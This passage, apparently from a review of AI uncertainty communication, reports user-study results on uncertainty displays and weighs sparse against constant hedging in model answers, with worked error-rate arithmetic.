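| Each word | 73.0%* | No significant change | No significant change | 64.8% |

An asterisk marks a significant difference from the group that saw no uncertainty. None of the displays improved accuracy, and the detailed ones had unwanted effects. Word shading made people agree with the model more often. Figures for each step made them check less, perhaps because the diagram gave the impression that the checking was already done. People may also assume that a claim without a warning is safe.

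This is weak evidence against claim-level hedging in general. The figures came from the model, were not selected for quality, and were often overconfident. Word probabilities partly measure the choice of wording, as the first section explains. The displays also differed in layout and in how the researchers obtained the figures, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of detail. It does show that more detailed information about uncertainty doesn't automatically make people more careful.

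### Decisive answers and constant hedging

Human raters and reward models tend to give hedged answers lower scores, as earlier sections describe, so developers have a commercial reason to leave hedges out. Users may also stop noticing a phrase that appears in every paragraph. Yona and colleagues reply in their 2026 paper that a hedge in a long answer can be attached to one date or one line of code, so that it informs readers without getting in their way.

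In Yang and colleagues' study, raters found biographies from a model trained with a 20% share of uncertain claims the most helpful, ahead of those from the original model. They said the admissions of uncertainty pointed to important facts the model didn't know. At a 60% share, ratings for helpfulness and fluency fell noticeably. Raters also preferred Liu and colleagues' varied hedges to the repetitive ones of an earlier method in at least 95% of comparisons, but both methods hedged, so the comparisons didn't test whether people would prefer no hedges at all.

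The reply does not address a drawback of sparse hedging, which is that fewer hedges leave more errors in sentences that readers will take as safe. Suppose an answer makes 30 claims, six of them false. If the model hedges six claims and half of those are false, three false claims remain among the 24 unhedged ones, an error rate of 12.5%, compared with 20% before hedging. If it hedges 12 claims, including five of the false ones, the rate drops to 5.6%, but 40% of the claims now carry a hedge. A model with an AUROC of 0.7 or 0.8 can't avoid this tradeoff between leaving errors unhedged and hedging much of the answer. A lone hedge is also easy to overlook, as readers in the *Pushback* experiment overlooked objections.

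A model can ease the problem and keep its text readable by omitting its most doubtful claims, as in Yang and colleagues' training examples. For an answer with 18 true and 28 false claims, a target of 20% means keeping the true ones, turning four or five of the false ones into admissions of doubt and omitting the rest.

Researchers do not yet know whether readers come to ignore hedges. Participants judged 40 answers in Steyvers and colleagues' experiments and eight in Villavicencio and colleagues', so neither study could detect a habit that forms over months of use.
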